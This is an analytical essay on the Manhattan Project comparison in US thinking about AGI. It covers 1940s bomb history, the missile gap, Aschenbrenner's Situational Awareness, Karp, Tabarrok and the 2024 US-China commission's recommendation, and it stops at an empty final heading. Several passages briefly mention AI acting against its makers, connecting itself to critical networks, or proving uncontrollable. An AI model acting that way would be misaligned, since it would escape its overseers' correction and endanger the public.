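# The Manhattan Project comparison in US national-security thinking about AGI

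## What was the Manhattan Project, and whom was it racing?

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. American aircraft dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The name has since become shorthand for a crash program, in which a government spends heavily, gives the work priority and tries several approaches at once to finish sooner, accepting that some of the effort will be wasted. Some American defense commentators now want the government to build advanced artificial intelligence this way, and in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended it.

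Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The case for hurrying rests on first-mover advantage, the brief or lasting gain from having a technology before rivals do. The extreme version is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In 1939 a few physicists feared that Adolf Hitler might gain a similar advantage.

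### The letter to Roosevelt

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei broke roughly in half when neutrons struck them. This splitting, which physicists named fission, released a great deal of energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, and a fast enough chain reaction would cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, concluded that Nazi Germany might build a bomb, since the discovery had been made there and the country had the scientists to follow it up.

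Szilard and Albert Einstein raised this worry with President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter of August 2, 1939. The full text, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces, is much more modest than the request to start the Manhattan Project that people often remember. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction now looked almost certain and that very powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". He thought they might be too heavy for aircraft and imagined one exploding in a boat in a harbor. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint a go-between to the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and raise money, perhaps from private donors, to speed up work then funded by university budgets. His only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin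 institute where scientists were repeating some of the American experiments.

Roosevelt's first response was small. He set up a committee that spent its first government money, $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's own history. Enrico Fermi, who was running the key chain-reaction experiments, thought a bomb was unlikely. As late as May 1941, a panel of American scientists told Vannevar Bush, the president's chief organizer of wartime science, not to expect one before 1945.

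In July 1941 Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study nuclear weapons. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling treats the report as the turning point in the American effort. If he is right, fear of Germany alone had led to very little in two years, and the money came once there was also a credible claim that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war.

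The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates the start of the full industrial effort to December 6, 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Gosling finds no single founding decision. Roosevelt allowed research and cost studies in October 1941, approved Bush's next report in January 1942, and authorized full-scale plants on December 28, 1942.

### How the project worked

The hard part was making the explosive. Uranium-235 is about 0.7% of natural uranium and chemically identical to the rest, so engineers could separate it only by exploiting a tiny difference in weight. They could push uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), bend a stream of charged atoms in a magnetic field, or spin the gas in centrifuges. They could also avoid this separation by making plutonium, a new element that forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, then called a "pile".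 In May 1942 Bush's section leaders could not tell which of the four methods would work, so they recommended pushing all four towards production at once.

That summer the Army took over. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York, and in September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days Groves had moved to buy a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated over, and had won a higher priority rating, which gave the project earlier access to scarce materials. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a popular history, repeats an estimate that the project was taking over half of all Army construction labor and steel in 1943, though the figure is secondhand and probably rough.

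In November 1942 Groves and his committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and ordered the three remaining methods straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted for the plutonium work, had warned him that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. He told the company to start design and construction anyway on December 1, the day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers froze the plant designs before the research behind them was finished, which later led to shutdowns and constant troubleshooting.

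*What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that much of the secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning of the project. Gosling notes that secrecy also freed Groves to make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Most workers had no idea what they were making, and many found out from the radio after Hiroshima. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports, partly on Groves's word, that congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank check in February 1944 while remaining completely in the dark. That last claim seems a little too strong, since Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed several of them that month and told them that the country was probably in a race with the enemy.

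By the end of 1946 the project had cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars by the Congressional Research Service's conversion. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 had been about $148 million. In its peak year the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product. People usually scale up the 0.4% figure to estimate what an equivalent effort would cost now. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, which appears to be a mistake, because monthly accounts from the standard history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. About 80% of the money went to plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, although most popular accounts focus on it.

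The project's workforce peaked at 125,310 employees in June 1944, less than two years after the Army arrived, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos. The peak understates how many people took part because turnover was high, at about 20% a month among the construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, or roughly 0.9% of the American labor force, compared with 0.2% for the peak headcount. His total could be off by a fair amount because he had to assume an average rate of turnover.

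### What Germany was doing

Until 1942 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German and American scientists had similar knowledge and had made similar progress. In the middle of that year, the American government committed to building a bomb and the German government decided against it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and the German physicists judged that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to matter in the war, and Germany was short of the labor and materials it would need. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued modest reactor research. Gosling writes that by the end of the war, Germany was little nearer to a weapon than at the start.

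The Federation of American Scientists (1994) offers a more flattering explanation, that German physicists quietly agreed to play down the bomb so they wouldn't be made to build one for Hitler. Perhaps some did hold back. But the practical reasons alone seem sufficient, given how much the project cost the United States, which was much richer than Germany and whose factories were not being bombed.

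In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium research in Chicago, wrote to Bush that the German threat was closer than anyone had supposed. He reasoned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that capable people with an early start must be ahead, and this conclusion also supported his request for a faster program. The German leadership turned away from a bomb that same month, around the time the United States moved from studying the bomb to building it.

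The Allies did not know for certain that there was no German threat until shortly before Germany's surrender (Preston 2017, a student thesis at Columbia University), but British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was going nowhere. It had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. The Federation of American Scientists dates the discovery to the summer of 1943, at least for British scientists. The British shared their view with Groves, who replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the matter as closed while any evidence pointed the other way.

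By June 1944 Stimson was telling congressmen about the race in the past tense. A mission called Alsos followed the advancing troops to seize German laboratories and question their staff. In November its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves does not seem to have been entirely sure until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

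Groves had a point, because an agent who saw no bomb project might have looked in the wrong place, and a mistake could have meant facing a nuclear-armed Hitler. But short of occupying Germany, the Allies could not have gathered enough intelligence to meet this standard of proof. And as the American plants grew, it became harder to believe that Germany could be running anything comparable under Allied bombing without somebody noticing.

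### Why the work went on

The scientists who feared the bomb most had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Germany from using one. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, an article on the scientists' postwar disarmament movement, explains their reasoning that only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop Hitler from using his bomb. Many of these scientists were Jewish refugees from Europe who knew what a Nazi victory would mean.

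Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, held this view and acted on it. He had doubts early on but stayed, according to a recollection in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. In March 1944, over dinner at a colleague's house, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. (Rotblat described this four decades later in *Rotblat Account* and did not vouch for the exact words.) When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file that made him out to be a Soviet spy. He showed that much of it was invented, but their chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried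 about his wife in Poland.

He seems to have been the only scientist who left on these grounds. When he asked others why they stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. He also wrote that he could not promise to behave any better himself if the same situation arose again.

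Meanwhile, the project's purpose had shifted. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the program's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Japan had no atomic bomb to deter. Szilard, one of the people most responsible for starting the work, petitioned in July 1945 for limits on the bomb's use. Einstein later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail.

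### The missile gap

American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of government advisers, warned of a coming "missile gap". Air Force and CIA analysts expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles within a few years. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back.

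Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, spent seventy hours a week on the problem. He and a colleague did not join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. By his account, a new secret estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages.

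Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union had encouraged the belief that it was racing. American secrecy also helped the belief persist. The Army and the Navy had doubted that there was a missile gap, but their views had little influence, and the estimate that disproved the gap was classified above top secret. By then the United States had built up its own missiles in response. How much sooner it did so because of the false alarm can only be guessed. The large Soviet build-up began about five years later.

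In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. This can happen even when the first state was responding to an imaginary threat, because the rival reacts to the steps it actually took. States also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

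## How did warnings about AI become a case for building it first?

On May 30, 2023, more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The count comes from *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Many signatories worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

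The statement relied on the nuclear comparison, meaning any comparison of advanced AI to nuclear weapons, their makers, their dangers or their control. Its organizers thought the comparison supported cooperation. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. He also said people should have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. That period is a poor example of cooperation, because those scientists talked a great deal about Hitler getting the bomb first, and many of them decided the answer was to build one.

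Altman and two colleagues had already proposed an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea in June, according to the Inquirer's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). But OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman's proposal appeared, also contained two ideas that advocates of a race would later use. It suggested that major governments might set up a joint project and fold many of the existing efforts into it. It also said that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, which raised the question of who would build it.

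### Karp's Oppenheimer moment

Alexander Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to American and allied armed forces. In July 2023, days after the film *Oppenheimer* opened, the New York Times published his essay on AI weapons. Fortune (2023) described him as the latest of many people, including the film's director, to compare AI with the atomic bomb.

Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, accepts most of the worried researchers' claims. He writes that nobody understands how the newest language models work, that fears about them are "not unjustified", and that engineers should build barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he rejects a halt, arguing that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with military uses. He quotes the economist Thomas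 Schelling's view that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and concludes that the United States needs the strongest software it can get.

On this reasoning, every warning that AI is dangerous strengthens the case for building it, because a more dangerous weapon would be worse to face without an equivalent. The argument holds only if adversaries will go ahead whatever the United States does, and Karp does not say which countries he means or what any of them was building.

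Karp ends with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, which he says urged Roosevelt to explore building a nuclear weapon, "and quickly". The letter was more tentative than that, and in the line Karp quotes, Einstein recommends quick action only "if necessary".

Karp admits that Palantir has a stake in the debate, since armies use its software to select targets, and he says the company's interests happen to align with the country's. In 2023 he complained that employees had pushed Google out of a Pentagon contract in 2018 and that Microsoft's employees had protested against an Army contract in 2019. He asked for closer collaboration between the state and the technology industry, but he did not ask the government to run a project or to aim for AGI.

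Karp's essay was clearly a reply to AI safety warnings. He names an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, and he quotes a Time magazine essay that predicted everyone on Earth would die. He never mentions the extinction statement, so its only connection to his essay is that it came out earlier.

### Other defense writers

Other defense writers have similarly linked the dangers of AGI to the race to build it. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, Zweibelson calls for a war philosophy that would let the "Free World" both "win the AGI race and avert existential risks". He accepts that the winner would still face some of those risks. A 2025 commentary on the national-security site War on the Rocks called a Chinese monopoly on advanced AGI a "strategic nightmare" and warned that spies could easily steal the technology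 from American companies.

A third commentary, Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence*, uses the same history but reaches a more cautious conclusion. It likens the present to when Leo Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, but it recommends defensive steps, such as physically isolating command-and-control systems and planning for surprise attacks that an enemy's AI has designed.

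A country that fears a cyberattack does not automatically need to be first with the weapon, because defenders can do a good deal against such an attack. Defense was not a real alternative for countries that feared an atomic bomb in 1939.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Karp had given a reason to race. *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published on June 4, 2024, made the fullest case that the race would be for AGI and that the state would have to run it. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund managing over $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in people believing his forecasts, although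 he also seems to have believed them himself.

Aschenbrenner was answering the safety movement directly. In his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he credits the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming early, but dismisses their calls for a pause as unworkable and says they overlook the threat from authoritarian states. He is equally critical of technology enthusiasts who deny the risks. His own position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead while avoiding a catastrophe.

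His political argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will give its first owner military dominance, perhaps with a lead of only months.
2. China can compete for it.
3. A close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side will dare to slow down for safety.
4. A treaty will not prevent that race, because a country that broke it could win.
5. The United States and its allies therefore need a comfortable lead, part of which they can spend on safety.
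6. Private companies can neither protect such a lead nor be trusted with the result, so the government must step in.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly about China's capacity. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner points out that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He estimates that Chinese AI chips delivered two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, a gap he thought China could afford, and he argues that China could steal the algorithms. He is much less sure about what China wants. He writes elsewhere in the essay that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously, but he recommends planning as if it will do so.

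Arthur Compton reasoned similarly in 1942, when he inferred from Germany's scientific ability that it must be ahead. Aschenbrenner is more careful, since he admits that the all-out Chinese effort had not started. But he was therefore arguing for a race before the main rival had joined it, and Beijing would find it hard to overlook an American project costing trillions of dollars. He would reply that progress in AI will alert Beijing anyway, so American restraint would gain nothing. A lot depends on whether he is right, and he offers little evidence.

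### How danger becomes a reason to lead

Premises three to five turn the warning into a case for going first. Suppose that halfway through building superintelligence, researchers notice signs that they cannot control it and want six months to investigate. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could accept the delay if it had a two-year lead, but that with only a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep building, for fear of what China was about to do.

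He thinks arms control would fail for a related reason. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months of progress on AI could be decisive, a country could gain a great deal by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise to share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's internal affairs in exchange for limits on superintelligence.

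This argument is better than Karp's because it accounts for the possibility of an accident, but it depends on the leader using its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that would happen, since the Americans carried on at full speed after the German threat had faded. They had less reason to stop than Aschenbrenner's imagined researchers would, because they were still at war and nobody thought the bomb might escape. Still, an organization set up to move fast may find it difficult to slow down, and the essay includes no mechanism that would make it do so.

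The first premise is also in some tension with the fifth. If a lead of months could be decisive, a rival who sees the United States pulling ahead has a strong reason to attack its data centers before that lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a note. The comfortable lead that is supposed to buy time for safety might therefore provoke the crisis it was meant to avoid.

### Why he expects officials to wake up late

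In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts how Washington will respond, based partly on the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income.

The other precedent is the atomic bomb, which Szilard saw was possible before most physicists did. Officials gave the early work little attention or money, and Szilard thought their slowness delayed it by at least a year. Experimental results gradually convinced more scientists, and then the government. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same pattern, with each new generation of models convincing more people until some frightening event settles the matter. That event might be an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies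 have been inside the leading laboratories.

His history is broadly right, though it makes the Americans look a little slower than they were. He says the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee ignored the British report for months. But Vannevar Bush received the draft only in July and had the president's approval for further research by October.

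The British report gave Bush a specific estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need and how long it would take. Aschenbrenner's nearest equivalent is a projection from trends in computing power and algorithms, which puts AGI at around 2027, and the political timetable depends on that date. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, told an audience of security lawyers and officials that the projection rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

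Aschenbrenner also chose two cases in which the late alarm was justified. In 1957 Washington became alarmed just as suddenly about a missile gap that did not exist. A government that acts suddenly after years of paying little attention may struggle to tell a justified alarm from a false one.

### Why he thinks private labs cannot keep the secrets

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner describes two things a spy would want. One is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They are stored in a large file, and anyone who copies it gets the finished system without paying to train it. The other is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models. A researcher could pass on some of these in an hour's conversation. He thought the secrets mattered more than the weights in 2024, because companies were then inventing the techniques that would lead to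 AGI and thousands of employees had access to them.

Aschenbrenner's evidence that the companies could not protect their algorithmic secrets or model weights is mixed. According to an American indictment, a Google employee took AI code by pasting it into a notes application and saving it as PDF files, even though Google's security was probably the best in the industry. Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on a security scale. By Aschenbrenner's reading, a company would need level 3 to defend against North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. He relies mainly on an unnamed expert for the claim that only the government could fix this. The expert thought China could probably still steal the weights from companies that did everything they could, and that bringing the chance of theft below 10% would take something like a government project.

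The government can vet employees, threaten leakers with prison and guard buildings with soldiers. Aschenbrenner also argues that a company that slows itself down by 10% to improve security may lose to its competitors, although the country would be better off if every company did the same.

Later writers have mostly agreed with Aschenbrenner that the labs' security is weak. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* concludes that AI companies remain a long way from security that could withstand a state, and that getting there would slow research a lot. But needing the government's help doesn't mean the government has to be in charge. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force describes about 40 people from across the industry working to give American labs the option of the highest level of protection within three years. Aschenbrenner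 mentions that some trading firms, without any state help, guard secrets that are just as easy to pass on. The state's own record is also poor. Soviet spies got bomb designs out of Los Alamos despite the fences, censorship and background checks.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example also fits his conclusion badly. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a reactor. Szilard persuaded him, after a furious argument, not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the measurement wrong. With no published American result to check against, the Germans pursued heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner writes that this mistake "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

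That is too strong, because German officials had practical reasons for turning away from a bomb in 1942. A bigger problem for his argument is that university scientists kept this secret voluntarily, more than a year before the government took over. The episode shows why secrecy can matter, but it is weak evidence that only the state can provide it.

### What the state would take over

Besides secrecy, Aschenbrenner favors a government role because he thinks it would be intolerable for a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He notes that the special arrangements AI companies had made to govern themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them, while courts, elections and an army that refuses illegal orders have lasted much longer. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds it odd that a self-described believer in the private sector forecasts an enormous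 nationalization. Aschenbrenner says he changed his mind after working at an AI company.

He does not expect literal nationalization, although he doesn't rule it out. The companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms, and the relationship could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian applications later, just as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make airliners. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because he thinks it was a mistake to keep the original Manhattan Project secret from Congress.

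| When | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Startling advances in AI, and annual AI revenues above $100 billion at large technology companies |
| 2026–27 | Alarm in Washington, and open discussion of an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026–28 | The government project begins |
| 2028–29 | AI systems rapidly improve AI research |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected the project to start has not ended. In November 2025 the White House announced an AI program "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*), but a program's name or slogan is weak evidence for the takeover he described.

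He insists that his main claim is descriptive, and that the project is coming whether or not it is a good idea. The Manhattan Project comparison can be a prediction like this one, or a recommendation that the United States build AGI through an urgent, state-led program, as it built the first atomic bombs. In practice he argues for both, since the same chapter calls the project the only sane option and says that an earlier start would be better.

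Forecasts of this kind can also help bring about what they predict. Officials who believe a race is inevitable have less reason to try to avoid it. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a version of this objection using securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security threat partly because influential people succeed in describing it as one. It is hard to measure how much Aschenbrenner's essay had this effect, but it was written for people who might act on it.

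### Tabarrok's reply

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, replied in July 2024. He accepted for the sake of argument that investment would keep growing, that it would produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military power, but he denied that a Manhattan Project would follow.

He pointed out that electricity meets the same conditions. It spread fast, a country without it could hardly fight a modern war, and factories need it to make every tank and missile. Yet private companies developed it and still produce most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy these things, often as one customer among many, and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. An enemy who knows how to generate electricity still cannot build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government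 controls so much of their supply chain.

Tabarrok asked whether AGI would be more like a bomb or more like electricity, and he used Aschenbrenner's own evidence against him. Aschenbrenner had stressed that raw AI models were "hobbled" until someone gave them tools and information about the job. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a system that added software for planning and using tools, solved 14% to 23%. If the raw model is an ingredient, an army can buy it openly and protect what it adds.

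Tabarrok's reply seriously weakens the claim that a government takeover of the AI industry is "inevitable". Military importance alone has rarely led governments to take over an entire industry. Aschenbrenner also cites espionage, the chain of command and safety, but these better explain why a government might want control than why it would have to take over the whole industry. Ownership of AI in 2023 was also closer to what Tabarrok describes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies that year and two built by governments.

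But electricity is a weak comparison in one important respect, because a model can be stolen. A thief who takes a model's weights and has enough chips can start running it, while someone who steals the plans for a power station still has to build one. The difficult and secret work on a bomber also comes near the end, whereas the difficult and expensive part of AI is training the model, and the tools around it have been fairly cheap to add. That resembles nuclear weapons, where making the uranium-235 or plutonium took most of the money, and it gives a government reason to care about the early stages of production. Tabarrok's programming example is also dated, because companies now train models to plan and use tools themselves.

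A government could protect those early stages without running them. It could set security rules for data centers, screen employees or restrict chip exports, as the United States was already doing. Aschenbrenner's milder version, in which AI companies become something like defense contractors, is fairly close to this. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the industry would have to work under those conditions. Tabarrok is probably right that a wholesale takeover is not the default, and Aschenbrenner is probably right that governments will not treat the most capable models as ordinary commercial goods.

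### The draft order of July 2024

Six weeks after *Situational Awareness* appeared, The Washington Post reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) that allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order for a second Trump administration that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The order would also require an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and create industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

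The document's existence is well established, since the Post had seen a copy, but its standing is much less clear. An anonymous source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had been involved. The institute's spokeswoman said that the draft was not its official position and that the institute received thousands of policy ideas. The campaign pointed to an old blog post, according to which no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorized member of his campaign team.

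The draft order is closer to what Karp had asked for a year earlier than to Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner had predicted a single project to build superintelligence under tight government control, while the draft set out several projects for military technology, along with less regulation and a larger role for industry. The Post's report mentioned neither Aschenbrenner nor AGI, and gave no evidence that the draft was based on his essay. It named Palantir among the contractors likely to benefit from greater military spending on AI, but did not report that Karp or Palantir helped write the order.

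There is better evidence that the essay reached people around Trump later that year. His daughter Ivanka recommended it on social media in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national program would require, cites the essay, her post and the congressional commission's annual report in the same footnote. The footnote shows that later advocates grouped the three together, but it isn't evidence that one led to the next.

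The move from warning to racing is easiest to document in individual people. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the benefits AI could bring. In it he argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* discusses this alongside Aschenbrenner's hope for a decisive advantage, though Amodei was not proposing a government crash program. He still worried about the risks, but he had come to think that democracies should lead in AI while facing them.

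## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024, and on what evidence?

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. The first recommendation was a Manhattan Project for AGI, a proposal that had until then appeared mostly in essays.

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members, who hold hearings, receive briefings (some classified) and report once a year. Its recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive branch acts on them.

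All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, according to the letter at the front of the report. Those figures describe the whole report, which also covers Taiwan, Hong Kong, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods. The members approved 32 recommendations as a package, so the vote does not show how much each member cared about the AGI program. They did agree that it was among the ten most important recommendations, where it is followed by a proposal to end the customs exemption for packages worth less than $800.

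### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like" program whose purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Specifically, it recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to support it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

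Multiyear contracting matters because Congress usually provides money one year at a time, while a large data center takes several years to plan, build and pay off. A company is more likely to start one if the government can commit to buying for more than a year.

The recommendation is very short for such a large program. It does not set a budget or deadline, or name an agency to run the program. It also includes no conditions about safety, protecting the finished system from theft, or what to do if researchers find they cannot control it.

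The commission defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every kind of mental work, but also said that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who published a critique the same day, pointed out that these are different standards. A system that did legal work, accounting and programming as well as a competent professional might meet the first but would fail the second, which is close to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

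Congress would need to know what it was paying for, even though people in the field use the term "AGI" loosely and a commission on trade and security could hardly be expected to settle its meaning. The scientists at Los Alamos could tell whether they had succeeded, because the bomb would either explode or not. Under the commission's definition, officials could declare the race won when a system matched people, or keep spending for years afterwards. A system that only matched people might not even deliver the advantage the race was meant to secure, since Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for military dominance, made five months earlier, rested on superintelligence.

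### How a DX rating works

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System is a set of rules that lets the US government have private companies fill certain orders first. It is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most defense orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating outranks both. The Pentagon's leadership reserves it for a few programs, such as strategic missiles and, in 2007, the armored trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

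Suppose an American factory can finish ten large transformers by June. (Transformers change the voltage of grid electricity so that a building can use it.) In January a city's electric utility orders all ten to replace worn-out equipment. In March a company building a data center for the AGI program orders ten of the same model, also for June, with a DX rating. The factory would normally have to accept the second order and fill it first. An Army base with a DO-rated order would have to wait too. The factory would then put the DX rating on its own orders for copper and steel, passing the priority down the supply chain. If the utility sued over the delay, the law would protect the factory.

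A DX rating changes which buyers wait for electrical transformers, but it does not increase the number produced. It also helps each holder less as the government grants it more widely. When two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, so a rating that covered everything in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could put data centers in competition with the missile programs that already have DX ratings.

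A DX rating would oblige Nvidia, an American company, to supply the program before a commercial cloud company that wanted the same chips. But Nvidia only designs its chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the advanced ones, as the commission notes elsewhere in the report, and an American priority rating does not bind a factory in Taiwan. The program could take a larger share of the chips that reached the United States, at the expense of other American buyers, some of which would probably be AI companies.

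### What the commissioners heard about AI

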